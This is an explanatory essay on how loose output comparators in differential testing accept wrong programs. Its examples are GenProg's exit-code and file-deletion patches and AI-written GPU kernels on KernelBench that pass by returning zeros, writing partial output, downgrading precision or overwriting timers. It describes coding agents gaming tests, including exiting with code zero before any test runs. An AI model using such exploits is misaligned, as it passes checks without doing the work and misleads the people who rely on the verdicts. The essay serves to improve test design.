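# Exploiting loose output equivalence in differential comparisons

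## What a differential comparison is and when it is loose

A differential comparison tests a new program, the candidate program, by running it on the same inputs as a trusted program that does the same job, the reference program. A piece of code called the comparator then compares their outputs and returns a single verdict on whether they count as equivalent. Programmers use this method to check a rewritten library, a new version of a compiler, or a faster replacement for a slow routine. Increasingly, the candidate comes from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, and people use the verdict to decide whether to keep the agent's work.

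Two correct programs seldom produce identical output, so most comparators treat outputs as equivalent despite some differences. Each difference they permit could also let an incorrect program pass.

### Testing without a list of right answers

An ordinary test pairs an input with an answer worked out beforehand, but for many programs nobody has that answer. This is usually called the test oracle problem, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. An oracle is whatever makes that distinction. Engineers face this problem in everyday work. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 Google engineers, one of whom explained that the team could not write real assertions because the correct solution was "almost impossible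 to find".

A second program supplies the missing answers. Utting, Webb and Hayes (2022), in *Differential Testing of a Verification Framework for Compiler Optimizations (Experience Paper)*, wanted to check a mathematical model of the internal language of GraalVM, a compiler for Java and other languages. That language has no formal definition to check against, so they ran Java programs and used the results as the expected answers.

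The method goes back to compiler testing at the computer maker DIGITAL, described in *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998). A generator produced random C programs, and several compilers translated each one. The test harness set a test aside if the compiler under test crashed or ran forever, if some but not all of the runs ended abnormally, or if every run finished but the outputs differed. It discarded all other tests. Later work varied what the compiler was compared with. *Compiler Testing* (Tang, Ren and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes comparisons between different compilers, between optimisation settings of one compiler, and between versions of one compiler.

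McKeeman's comparison was already loose in places by design. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two results can differ and both be right. The testers were also not interested in rounding differences, so they had the generated programs print only a few significant digits of each fractional number. This looseness does little harm in a hunt for bugs, because a missed bug is one among many and millions of further tests will follow, while a false alarm wastes an engineer's time. It matters more when the same procedure is used to accept a candidate program, because agreement between the outputs, which McKeeman's harness discarded as uninteresting, is now the reason for trusting the program.

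The verdict can also be no more reliable than the reference. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) argue that the verdict's strength depends on how independent the reference is. They rank a separately developed program above agreement among several programs from one language model, though they offer this ranking as a conceptual claim, not a measurement. Programs from one model may well share a mistake, and no comparator can detect a mistake on which both sides agree. Occasionally the user wants to match the reference even where it is wrong. McKeeman mentions companies retiring an old compiler, whose customers need the old behaviour whether it was right or not. Otherwise "correct" has to mean correct for the task, and matching the reference is only evidence of that.

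### Three decisions inside the comparator

The designer of a comparator first decides what it observes. It might read the printed text, the returned values, the files a program leaves behind, or only the exit code, which is a number the program returns to the operating system when it ends, conventionally zero for success. The comparator cannot detect differences in anything it does not read, however large they are.

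Normalisation rewrites both outputs into a common form before comparing them, for example by sorting lines, removing spaces or converting number formats. Sometimes this is clearly right. When Utting and colleagues first ran their translated tests, 97% of the test methods with true-or-false results failed only because the two sides stored the answer in different numbers of bits. Converting all such answers to 32 bits removed the mismatch.

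The last decision is how much of the remaining difference to allow. For numbers this is usually a tolerance, but it can also be a list of permitted substitutions. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) describes DIRIGO, a tool that compares numerical programs as symbolic expressions. Its users can declare that a common approximation of GELU, a function found in many neural networks, counts as equal to the exact function. This allowance is on in the tool's evaluations unless otherwise stated.

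A comparator can pass a wrong program (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). An invented example shows how loosening each of the three decisions trades false rejections for false acceptances.

Suppose the reference program reads a year of sales and prints each region's average sale for every month. The task requires the months in calendar order and the averages rounded to the cent, but allows the regions in any order. A comparator that requires all text to match, including progress messages, rejects a correct candidate whose progress messages are worded differently. Comparing only the report accepts that candidate, but also accepts one that prints a perfect report and then deletes the sales file. It still rejects a correct candidate that lists South before North. Sorting all the lines before comparing them fixes this, but also accepts a candidate that prints the months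 in the wrong order. A third correct candidate prints 12.35 where the reference prints 12.34, because the true average is almost exactly halfway between them. A one-cent tolerance accepts it, but also accepts a candidate that always rounds down and so understates about half of the averages.

However, a comparator can reduce both errors at once if its rules match what the task leaves open. For example, a comparator that sorts the regions as blocks and leaves the months in place accepts the South-first program and still rejects the scrambled one. But someone has to write such rules for each task, which takes more work than using general-purpose rules.

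### The standard numeric test

For numerical output most comparators use one inequality. It appears in the documentation of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, and in that of PyTorch's *torch.testing*, the testing module of a widely used neural-network library:

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

Here atol, the absolute tolerance, is the fixed part of the permitted difference, and rtol, the relative tolerance, sets the part that grows with the size of the reference output. The comparator applies the test to each number in the output, and all of them must pass. With both tolerances at 0.01, two reference values give:

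- reference 100: permitted difference 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.01
- reference 0.001: permitted difference 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01001

When the reference value is 100, the candidate must come within about one per cent, but when it is 0.001, the candidate may miss by ten times that value, so an answer of zero passes. The NumPy documentation warns that its default settings count 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as close, although one is double the other. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) points out that a block of zeros passes the check on a benchmark problem whose correct outputs are all tiny.

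Passing this test does not make two outputs equivalent in the mathematical sense, though they are usually called equivalent, because mathematical equivalence holds in both directions and this relation may not. With rtol at 0.1 and atol at zero, a candidate of 90 passes against a reference of 100, since the difference and the allowance are both 10. If the two values are swapped, the allowance falls to 9 and the comparison fails.

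A true equivalence is also transitive: if A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Comparison within a tolerance lacks this property. With atol at 0.01 and rtol at zero, a rewrite that returns 1.009 passes against an original that returns 1.000. A second rewrite that returns 1.018 passes against the first but would fail against the original. If an agent improves a routine step by step and each accepted version becomes the next reference, the output can therefore drift from the original by up to *n* times atol after *n* steps. With a purely relative tolerance, the error compounds by up to a factor of (1 + rtol)ⁿ, so a hundred rewrites at 1% each can multiply the output by about 2.7.

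Keeping the original program as the reference throughout prevents the drift, but in practice the reference often changes. Gulzar and colleagues found that about 70% of teams at Google compared against a version known to be good, either the one in production or one they had marked as a standard. A production version changes with every release. Noise also makes gradual change harder to notice. One engineer reported being unable to detect "a slow crawl" and had seen a significant regression reported when a program was compared with itself.

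### Why correct programs give different numbers

Setting both tolerances to zero is rarely an option. Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so adding the same numbers in two legitimate orders can give different results. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives the same result. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

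Real machines keep many more digits, but the effect remains. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, shuffled lists of 64-bit numbers and added them up again. The total changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a hundred numbers and by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. The latter is larger than the tolerance in some tests in CP2K, a program for quantum-mechanical simulation, which can be as low as 10⁻¹⁴.

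The problem is worst in GPU kernels, which are small programs that each run one numerical operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. A kernel splits the work among thousands of threads that run at the same time. If the threads add their partial results in whatever order they finish, the same kernel can return slightly different sums on the same input. Two kernels by different programmers will also divide the work differently, and may use different number formats for their running totals.

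The resulting differences vary by many orders of magnitude. *MKEvolve* (2026), a framework for generating kernels with cooperating AI agents, compares correct GPU results with 32-bit results from a CPU. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest error ranges from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, to about 10⁻³ for a convolution, an operation common in image processing. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with far fewer significant digits, the largest error reaches about 0.5 for matrix multiplication. PyTorch therefore varies its default rtol by format, from 0.0000013 for 32-bit numbers to 0.016 for bfloat16, but one default per format cannot fit operations whose errors differ this much.

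Language models now write many GPU kernels to save computing time. The best-known test of how well they do it is KernelBench, a collection of problems that each come with a PyTorch reference. A model writes a kernel, and the benchmark compares its output with the reference's on a few random inputs, using the inequality above. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), every published benchmark in this family does much the same, with input sizes and tolerances fixed for each kernel. The tolerance may not be the main weakness, though it attracts most of the argument. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) attributes the gap in correctness mainly to what the standard check probes, and only secondarily to where the threshold is set. A kernel that crashes, or that returns an ordinary number where the reference returns an error value,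 is wrong at any tolerance, but a comparator can reject it only if someone runs an input that triggers the fault.

### Accident and selection

A programmer's mistake can accidentally fall within what the comparator permits, and a team can estimate from its past bugs how often to expect this. That estimate no longer applies when somebody generates many candidates and keeps those that pass.

Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct and *b* the share of wrong candidates that the comparator accepts, and suppose it accepts every correct one. Among the accepted programs, the share that are wrong is then

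(1 − p) · b / (p + (1 − p) · b)

A comparator that rejects 95% of wrong programs has a *b* of 0.05. If half of the candidates are correct, about 5% of the programs it accepts are wrong. On a hard task where one candidate in a hundred is correct, 83% of the programs accepted by the same comparator are wrong.

Ranking the kernels that pass the check by speed makes the problem worse, because a kernel that skips part of its work tends to finish sooner. Agarwal and colleagues found two wrong softmax kernels among their accepted results, and for two days they thought one of them was their best. The model had not been trained against the check, and the kernels arose, in their words, "with no optimisation pressure". The faulty kernel appeared by chance and then ranked first because it was fast.

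Training changes *b* itself. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and if the comparator's verdict serves as the reward, a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Some types of fault are also much more likely to pass than others. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in correct kernels, a technique known as mutation analysis, and found that KernelBench's check missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults and 78.6% of those that reduced numerical precision. A model rewarded for passing would therefore probably drift towards precision faults. Du and colleagues conclude that such a model learns to write kernels that pass, not necessarily correct ones. These claims about training are inferences, because the paper measured only the check, but they follow closely from how the reward works.

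Exploiting a loose comparison does not require intent. A search that makes random edits and keeps whatever passes can arrive at the same program as an agent that read the comparator's code and deliberately exploited its looseness. A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary programming mistakes will usually be too low for programs produced by a search, and more so the longer the search ran.

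## Deciding which outputs to compare

A command-line program prints its results to standard output and its warnings and errors to a separate text stream, error output. It returns an exit code when it ends, and it may also write files, delete them or start other programs. A function inside a larger program returns a value and may also alter the data it received. A comparator that leaves out any of these accepts some wrong programs, and the table gives an invented example for each.

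| What the comparator leaves out | A wrong program that it then accepts |
|---|---|
| Exit code | Prints the right report but signals failure, so the script that runs it every night stops there |
| Standard output | Finishes normally and prints the wrong total |
| Error output | Skips damaged records without the warning that the reference prints |
| Files | Prints "saved" and writes nothing, or deletes a file it should have kept |
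| Return value | Writes the right messages to a log and returns the wrong number |
| Inputs after the run | Returns the correct median of a list but leaves the caller's list in a different order |
| Final state | Confirms an order and never stores it in the database |
| Calls to other programs | Produces the right backup and sends it to the wrong server |

Some recent benchmarks for coding agents and translation tools compare many kinds of output together. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden et al., 2026) tests tools that translate C programs into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. For a complete program, it compares standard output, error output and the exit code with those of the C original. For a library, a collection of functions that other programs call, it compares the state the library returns to its caller. Its newer test format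 also covers every file that a run creates, modifies or deletes. *SkillScriptBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that revise packages of scripts, also checks the arguments a script passes in the calls it makes.

### Exit codes and the GenProg patches

The exit code is the easiest of these to compare because it is a single number. But an exit code of zero, which signals success, shows only that the program reported no failure. The program may still have printed the wrong answer or no answer.

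Automated program repair provides the best-documented example. GenProg, a system from 2009, repairs C programs by imitating evolution. It deletes, copies and moves pieces of the program's code at random, runs each edited version on a set of tests, and makes further edits to the versions that pass the most. When a version passes every test, GenProg reports the edits as a patch. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. The developers of two later systems, RSRepair and AE, reported similar results on the same collection of defects.

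In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches, ran the patched programs on the same test inputs, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches gave correct output on every input. GenProg accepted only patches that passed the tests, so the tests must have been passing wrong output.

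Most of the trouble came from two programs, one of which was libtiff, a library for image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the tools returned exit code zero, so a patched tool could write a damaged image, or none, and still pass. When Qi and colleagues compared the actual outputs, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches failed. As they understood it, libtiff's developers had written these scripts. The scripts were probably adequate for people who were trying to write a correct change and would have noticed missing images.

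The other program was the interpreter for the php language. Its developers had used php to write the script that runs each test, and GenProg's test harness ran that script with the patched interpreter, so a patch could break the script used to test it. The harness also discarded the part of the status number in which Unix records a crash, so a crash looked like a zero. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, describes in the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* a patch that passed because it made php crash every time. Qi and colleagues, in their conference slides, reduce another accepted patch to a single instruction that exits immediately with code zero. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 28 php defects, but only 5 of those defects had a patch that gave correct output on the test inputs.

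A comparator that read the full output would have rejected all of these patches, but other incorrect patches would still have passed. For 18 defects, GenProg had at least one patch that gave correct output on every test input, which Qi and colleagues call a plausible patch. Only 2 of the 18 had a correct patch. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, either by removing code or by inserting an instruction that skips it. Typically, one test input triggered the defect and no other input used the same feature, so a patch that removed the feature passed every test. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and reopened a known security hole. Because the patched programs' outputs on the test inputs were correct, rejecting these patches would have required more inputs rather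 than a stricter comparison. By this count, 37 of the 55 claimed repairs were wrongly accepted because of the comparison and 16 because of the choice of inputs.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. With corrected test scripts, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, at least as many as any of the three earlier systems. Kali is a useful baseline because if a tool that can only delete code passes as many tests as one that can also add it, passing those tests is little evidence of repair.

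They also reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong patch, using the corrected scripts and new tests that exposed the earlier mistakes. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong, and after two more tests it produced none. The stricter comparison removed the wrong patches, but GenProg did not find correct ones, possibly because its edits could seldom produce them. The edits available to SPR, a later system, included correct patches for 20 of the defects, and only 3 of those patches were available to GenProg.

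Weimer recalls a case with a better outcome, in which GenProg was repairing a small web server with five tests. It first closed a security hole by removing the server's ability to receive submitted data, but adding a sixth test led it to a good repair. Stricter checks therefore improve the accepted programs only if the generator can write a correct one, though they reduce the number of wrong programs accepted in either case.

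### Exit codes in tests of coding agents

Coding agents can use the same shortcut. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a Python solution that ends the test process with exit code zero before any test has checked anything. A harness that reads only the exit code cannot distinguish this from a run in which every test passed. The harness also needs evidence that the tests ran, such as a count of completed tests from a process the solution cannot stop.

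Loose checks also appear when an agent writes the tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write a new program with the same behaviour. The 200 originals range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. Another agent writes the tests by running the original on many inputs and turning the results into checks on standard output, exit codes and files. Some of these checks are weak. They might test only the exit code, look for a short string somewhere in the output, or pass if any one of several conditions holds.

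Yang and colleagues flag such checks automatically and ask the agent to revise them. They also run every test on a dummy program, which passed 18.5% of the tests on average without this feedback and 3.7% with it. They then discard any tests the dummy still passes. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, although their ranking stayed the same. A benchmark that only ranks models could use the weaker tests, but a score inflated by 20 points or more would seriously mislead a team deciding whether to use a rebuilt program.

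### When both programs fail

A comparator that checks several kinds of output can still accept a useless candidate if the reference fails too. Suppose the test machine lacks a library that the reference and the candidate both need. Both stop immediately, print nothing to standard output and return exit code 1, so the comparator reports a match. It would also accept a candidate that did nothing but return 1. Some harnesses make these false matches more likely by catching errors and recording a blank result, because two blank results are equal.

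*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts an extreme version of this from GenProg's history. In one set of experiments, a candidate's score depended on how little its output differed from the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One had deleted the stored files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave it and all the others perfect scores. In Weimer's shorter account, the candidate deleted the trusted output and printed nothing.

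Neither account gives the scoring code, but the mistake is easy to make. For example, a script might run *diff*, the standard Unix tool for comparing files, and count the lines of difference it prints. If one file is missing, *diff* writes an error message to error output, and the script counts zero differences. The script should treat a missing reference as a failure of the test itself and leave the candidate unscored. The experiment also let one candidate change the conditions for all the others. Separate working directories and a protected copy of the reference outputs would have prevented this.

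The usual safeguard is to check the reference before comparing anything with it. *ENCRUST* (2026), a system for translating C into Rust, first runs the original program twice on each generated input and discards the input if the program crashes or the two outputs differ. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) has an agent add tests during translation and instructs it to ensure that each new test first passes on the C program.

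However, the comparison should not discard every input on which the reference reports an error. A program that reads dates should reject 31 February, and a comparator that never tries such inputs will accept a candidate that turns it into 3 March. An expected error is part of the correct behaviour, so the test should record in advance that the reference will reject this input and how. The comparator can then require the same kind of error from the candidate. If the reference rejects the date as invalid and the candidate runs out of memory, both runs end in an error, but only the reference's behaviour is correct.

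### Comparing only part of the output

Comparators sometimes read only part of the right observable, which can be a programming accident. In Python, the usual way to go through two lists in pairs stops at the end of the shorter list, so a candidate that returns the first three of a thousand correct values passes. A candidate that returns an empty list also passes, since there are no pairs to compare. NumPy's function for comparing arrays within a tolerance stretches a single number to match a whole array, so if the correct output is a thousand copies of 0.5, a candidate that returns 0.5 once passes.

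Checking a property of the output instead of its values can leave the same gap. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial of GenProg on a faulty sorting program where the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

Designers also deliberately compare only part of the output to save time or memory. If a fault corrupts 1% of the values and the comparator checks 100 positions at random, it misses the fault about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 positions, it misses about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the bad values are scattered and that the comparator picks the positions after the candidate has run. A comparator that always reads the same slice will never detect a fault outside it, however often the test runs. It also favors candidates that compute only that slice, because they run faster.

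A test in vLLM, a widely used library for running language models, had this weakness. The test covered GPU kernels for Mamba2, a type of neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running state. The kernels pack text from several requests together and process it in chunks of fixed size. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes a fault in which a kernel used the wrong memory offset, corrupting the output whenever a request with an existing state began partway through a long enough chunk.

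These kernels output many parallel parts, called heads, each with many channels. The test compared only one channel of one head. For most chunk sizes it also set both atol and rtol to 0.5, so for a reference value of 1 it accepted anything from 0 to 2. It never tried packed requests in bfloat16.

Shi's replays of the fault suggest that the loose tolerance was not the main reason the test missed it. The faulty kernel's errors exceeded the test's own tolerances in 75 of 80 runs. The narrow slice or the choice of inputs probably did more to hide the fault, though the replays do not separate their effects.

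The developers' fix reduced the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01 and made the test compare more of the output. A second fault in the same code remained until a later release. It gave the carried-over state the wrong weight when a request began inside one chunk and continued into the next. The stricter test did not reveal it, presumably because no test used an input that it affected.

### When to leave an observable out

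Each added observable can also make the comparator reject a correct program. The comparator should ignore an observable if the task leaves it open and nobody outside the program depends on it. This varies by task. In the benchmark by Okhravi and colleagues, someone translating a complete program may rename and reorganise its internal functions, because users never call them directly, but someone translating a library must keep its functions' names and argument types, because other programs call them.

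Progress messages, temporary files and the order in which a program reads its inputs can often be left out on these grounds. Error output is harder, because it mixes messages nobody needs with warnings people rely on, and rules that ignore the wording of errors can easily hide the errors themselves. Relaxing one part of an observable is usually better than dropping all of it. Okhravi and colleagues compare both text streams exactly by default, but let a test specify a pattern where an exact match would be too strict, as with fractional numbers.

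Sometimes the input should be left out instead. The C standard does not define what happens after certain programming errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array, so the reference may have no correct output to match. Okhravi and colleagues expect a translation, in principle, to reproduce whatever the compiled C program consistently does, but their automatic scoring skips tests known to trigger undefined behaviour, which they assess separately.

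Comparing many outputs need not cause many false rejections. Yang and colleagues audited their 200 tasks for output that might depend on how a program is written, such as the exact digits of a fractional number. They found 5 tasks that could plausibly produce such output, and none of the tests for those tasks checked it. Their agents could also run the original program to see what it printed. An agent working only from a written description would have more trouble matching incidental details.

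Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who developed GenProg, argue in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that losing functionality is sometimes acceptable. They revisit an experiment in which GenProg patched a web server against a remote attack. Such a patch might close the hole but stop the server from replacing single characters in text. The researchers replayed 12,000 past php requests, and the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They suggest that deleting a little-used feature may be reasonable when the threat is severe and no human operator is available. The argument is fair for that server, but it depends on a byte-by-byte comparison over realistic requests, and comparing only exit codes could not have supported it.

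### An order for the checks

The order matters because some later checks mean nothing if an earlier one has failed. In particular, a comparison of values can pass simply because there are no values to compare. A workable sequence is:

1. Give each program its own copy of the inputs and its own working directory, and keep a further copy that neither program can change. If the two programs share an array and the candidate runs first, it can fill the array with zeros and so change the answer that the reference computes.
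2. Run the reference and confirm that it succeeds. On an ordinary input it should finish normally and produce all the outputs that the test expects. On an input that should cause an error, it should produce that error. If it does anything else, report a broken test and give no verdict on the candidate.
3. Compare how the two runs ended, including the exit code, any crash and the type of error. Limit the elapsed time as well as the processor time, because Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg answered a limit on processor time with programs that slept forever.
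4. Check that the candidate's output is complete. It should have the same files, the same number of records, and arrays of the same shape and number format. The right shape does not prove that the candidate filled it in, as with GPU kernels that write little of their output.
5. Compare the values across the whole output. If that is too expensive, pick the positions at random after the candidate has finished.
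6. Compare the inputs with the protected copy, and look for files that the candidate changed without being asked to. Where the task is to modify the input, as when sorting a list in place, the modified input is an output and belongs in steps 4 and 5.

Running a few programs that ought to fail is a useful check before relying on the result. Weimer proposes asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test. Each takes a few lines to write, and the program that always crashes would have exposed the error in the php harness before GenProg ran.

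## How wrong programs pass a numeric tolerance

Even a comparator that reads the whole output needs a tolerance for how far each number may be from the reference. If the tolerance is larger than the correct numbers themselves, the comparator accepts almost any output. This happens on several problems in KernelBench, the benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels.

### KernelBench's check

KernelBench tests each kernel on five sets of random inputs with fixed array sizes, and the kernel must satisfy the standard inequality on all five. The version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, keeps the same default.

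Accounts of KernelBench's tolerance differ. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes an absolute tolerance of 0.01 and mentions no relative one. The developers' announcement, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, gives 0.01 for both the absolute and relative tolerances. It calls this threshold generous and says it leaves room for changes of precision and alternative algorithms.

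The setting has since become stricter for 32-bit numbers (fp32). The code that Agarwal and colleagues quoted in September 2026 sets both tolerances to 10⁻⁴ for fp32 and to 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats fp16 and bfloat16. The change may be fairly recent, since *The FM Agent* (2025), a paper on a kernel-writing system, still gives the benchmark's tolerance as 10⁻² and reports using a stricter 10⁻⁴ for its own runs. Two kernels reported as correct on KernelBench may therefore have been checked against tolerances that differ by a factor of 100.

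*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defends its choice of five test inputs with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. Fifty kernels passed on all five inputs and also on all of 100 inputs. Nineteen returned wrong values every time, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an array of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is good evidence that testing on 100 inputs of the same kind catches few errors that five would miss, but not that the 50 accepted kernels were correct. A kernel that passes only because the tolerance is wide will pass on the hundredth input for the same reason as on the first.

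### The softmax kernels

One KernelBench problem asks for the softmax of a matrix with 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each. The outputs in each row sum to one, so they average 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the largest is 4.02 × 10⁻⁶. At a tolerance of 10⁻², the comparator accepts errors about 2,500 times as large as the largest correct output.

A kernel that returns only zeros misses each value by the value itself, so it passes if every reference value satisfies

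|reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|, or |reference| ≤ atol / (1 − rtol)

With both tolerances at 10⁻², the limit is about 0.0101.

The two wrong softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues found among their accepted results both passed this way. One applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 numbers instead of to the whole row. Each of the 384 blocks in a row summed to one, so the row summed to 384. The average output, about 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, was 384 times too large but only a tenth of the tolerance. The other kernel, which scored a speedup of 283 times, wrote 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026. Both figures fit a kernel that writes 1,024 correct values in each row and leaves the rest at zero, since 1,024/393,216 is 0.0026. The researchers investigated it only because no kernel could move that much data so quickly.

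The fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times stricter, would reject the first of these kernels. That kernel did most of the arithmetic, but its errors are all several times larger than 10⁻⁴. The stricter tolerance would still accept the second kernel, which did almost none of the arithmetic but is never wrong by more than 4 × 10⁻⁶, and it would also accept a block of zeros.

An atol of 10⁻⁶ would reject the zeros and probably suit fp32 softmax, but it would also reject correct convolutions, whose errors can be a thousand times larger in the *MKEvolve* measurements.

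Agarwal and colleagues tested 60 of the benchmark's single-operation problems and found that zeros pass four of them at the bfloat16 tolerance and two at the fp32 tolerance:

| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 10⁻² | Zeros pass at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.02 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 3.98 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | yes |
| Minimum along one axis | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | yes | no |
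| L2 normalisation | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | yes | no |

Three of the four rescale an array to a fixed overall size, so each output shrinks as the array grows. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports enlarging many problems because the originals finished in microseconds, and the time needed to start a kernel hid the differences between good and bad kernels. Lengthening a softmax's rows makes it easier to time but weakens the numeric check, because the outputs are smaller.

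The figure of four in 60 covers only the crudest exploit. On other problems, a kernel can pass by computing the few large outputs correctly and returning zero for every value below 0.01.

### Precision downgrades

A kernel can also do the right calculation with too little precision. In a precision downgrade, an agent asked for an fp32 result converts the inputs to fp16, does the calculation in that format and converts the answer back. The output is in fp32, so a check on the format alone misses the downgrade. The kernel runs faster because 16-bit numbers take half the memory and graphics processors multiply them faster.

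Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA observed this often in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. When they ran optimising agents on it, their checks flagged 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluation. Precision downgrades were the most common kind, with 259 kernels (6.4% of all submissions), followed by overwriting the functions that measure time, with 134 kernels.

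KernelBench's original tolerance is too loose to detect that a value near 1 was rounded to fp16 or bfloat16. Neighbouring fp16 numbers near 1 are about 0.00098 apart, so rounding to fp16 moves a value by at most 0.00049. The tolerance permits a difference of 0.02, about 40 times as much. Rounding to bfloat16 moves a value by up to 0.0039, which is also well within the tolerance.

At 10⁻⁴, the permitted difference near 1 is 0.0002, so a large share of the rounded values fail, and so does the kernel. But the gaps between fp16 numbers shrink as the numbers get smaller, while atol stays the same, so a single rounding to fp16 always passes for outputs below 0.5. The stricter setting therefore detects the downgrade on problems with large outputs but can miss it on problems with small ones. *The FM Agent* describes 10⁻⁴ as matching the precision of fp16, but it is about ten times finer than the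 spacing near 1, so it would reject many correctly computed fp16 results.

Lin and colleagues responded by tightening the tolerances, which they set separately for each workload based on the reference's behaviour. Besides atol and rtol, their comparator has a setting for the share of values that must match. This helps when a few outputs are unusually sensitive to rounding, but if the required share were 99%, a kernel could get one value in a hundred wrong by any amount.

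The choice of baseline affects how much an agent gains from lower precision, because a kernel that is faster only through lower precision has no advantage over a reference that lowers it too. Turing, an AI company, describes a revision of KernelBench by Meta that compares candidates with a reference running in TF32, a lower-precision format that NVIDIA chips can use to multiply fp32 matrices. The revision also tests on hidden kinds of input. The best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than the reference on average. Turing does not give separate figures for the two changes, so the drop cannot be attributed to precision alone.

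Programmers have also deliberately given up precision for speed. *Stochastic Optimization of Floating-Point Programs with Tunable Precision* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2014) describes a search that makes random edits to the machine code of numerical routines, looking for the fastest code that stays within an error limit set by the user. Some of the resulting routines ran up to six times faster than the originals in Intel's hand-written mathematics library. The user chose the limit to suit a program that could tolerate the error, such as a ray tracer. Benchmark designers usually choose a tolerance so that correct kernels will pass, but a search for speed will use up the allowed error whatever the reason for allowing it.

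### Missing terms

Many formulas contain a term that hardly matters on ordinary inputs. Layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, subtracts the average of a row and divides by the square root of its variance plus a small constant, often 10⁻⁵. If the variance is 1, leaving out the constant changes the result by about five parts in a million, which is within all of these tolerances. But if all the numbers in a row are equal, which almost never happens with random test inputs, the variance is zero and a kernel without the constant divides zero by zero.

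The choice of inputs can hide a much larger omission. RMS normalisation divides each number by the square root of the row's mean square. Benchmarks usually draw their inputs from the standard normal distribution, so the mean square of a long row is close to 1, and so is its square root. A kernel that omits the square root therefore gives nearly the right answer on these rows. On real data with a mean square of 4, its outputs would be half the correct size.

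*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* plants ten faults, including this one, in otherwise correct kernels and reports that the standard check accepts them all. For faults that distort every output, the paper's explanation is that the check tests a single array size with a tolerance wider than the error. That is hard to accept for some of them. One faulty kernel omits the factor of 0.5 in GELU and so doubles every output. The error then equals the correct value, so a doubled output passes under the same condition as a zero. With a tolerance of 10⁻², every correct output would have to be below about 0.01 in magnitude, but the GELU of 1 is 0.84. KernelBench's check should reject this kernel on ordinary inputs, and a check that accepted it must have had a far looser tolerance or very small inputs.

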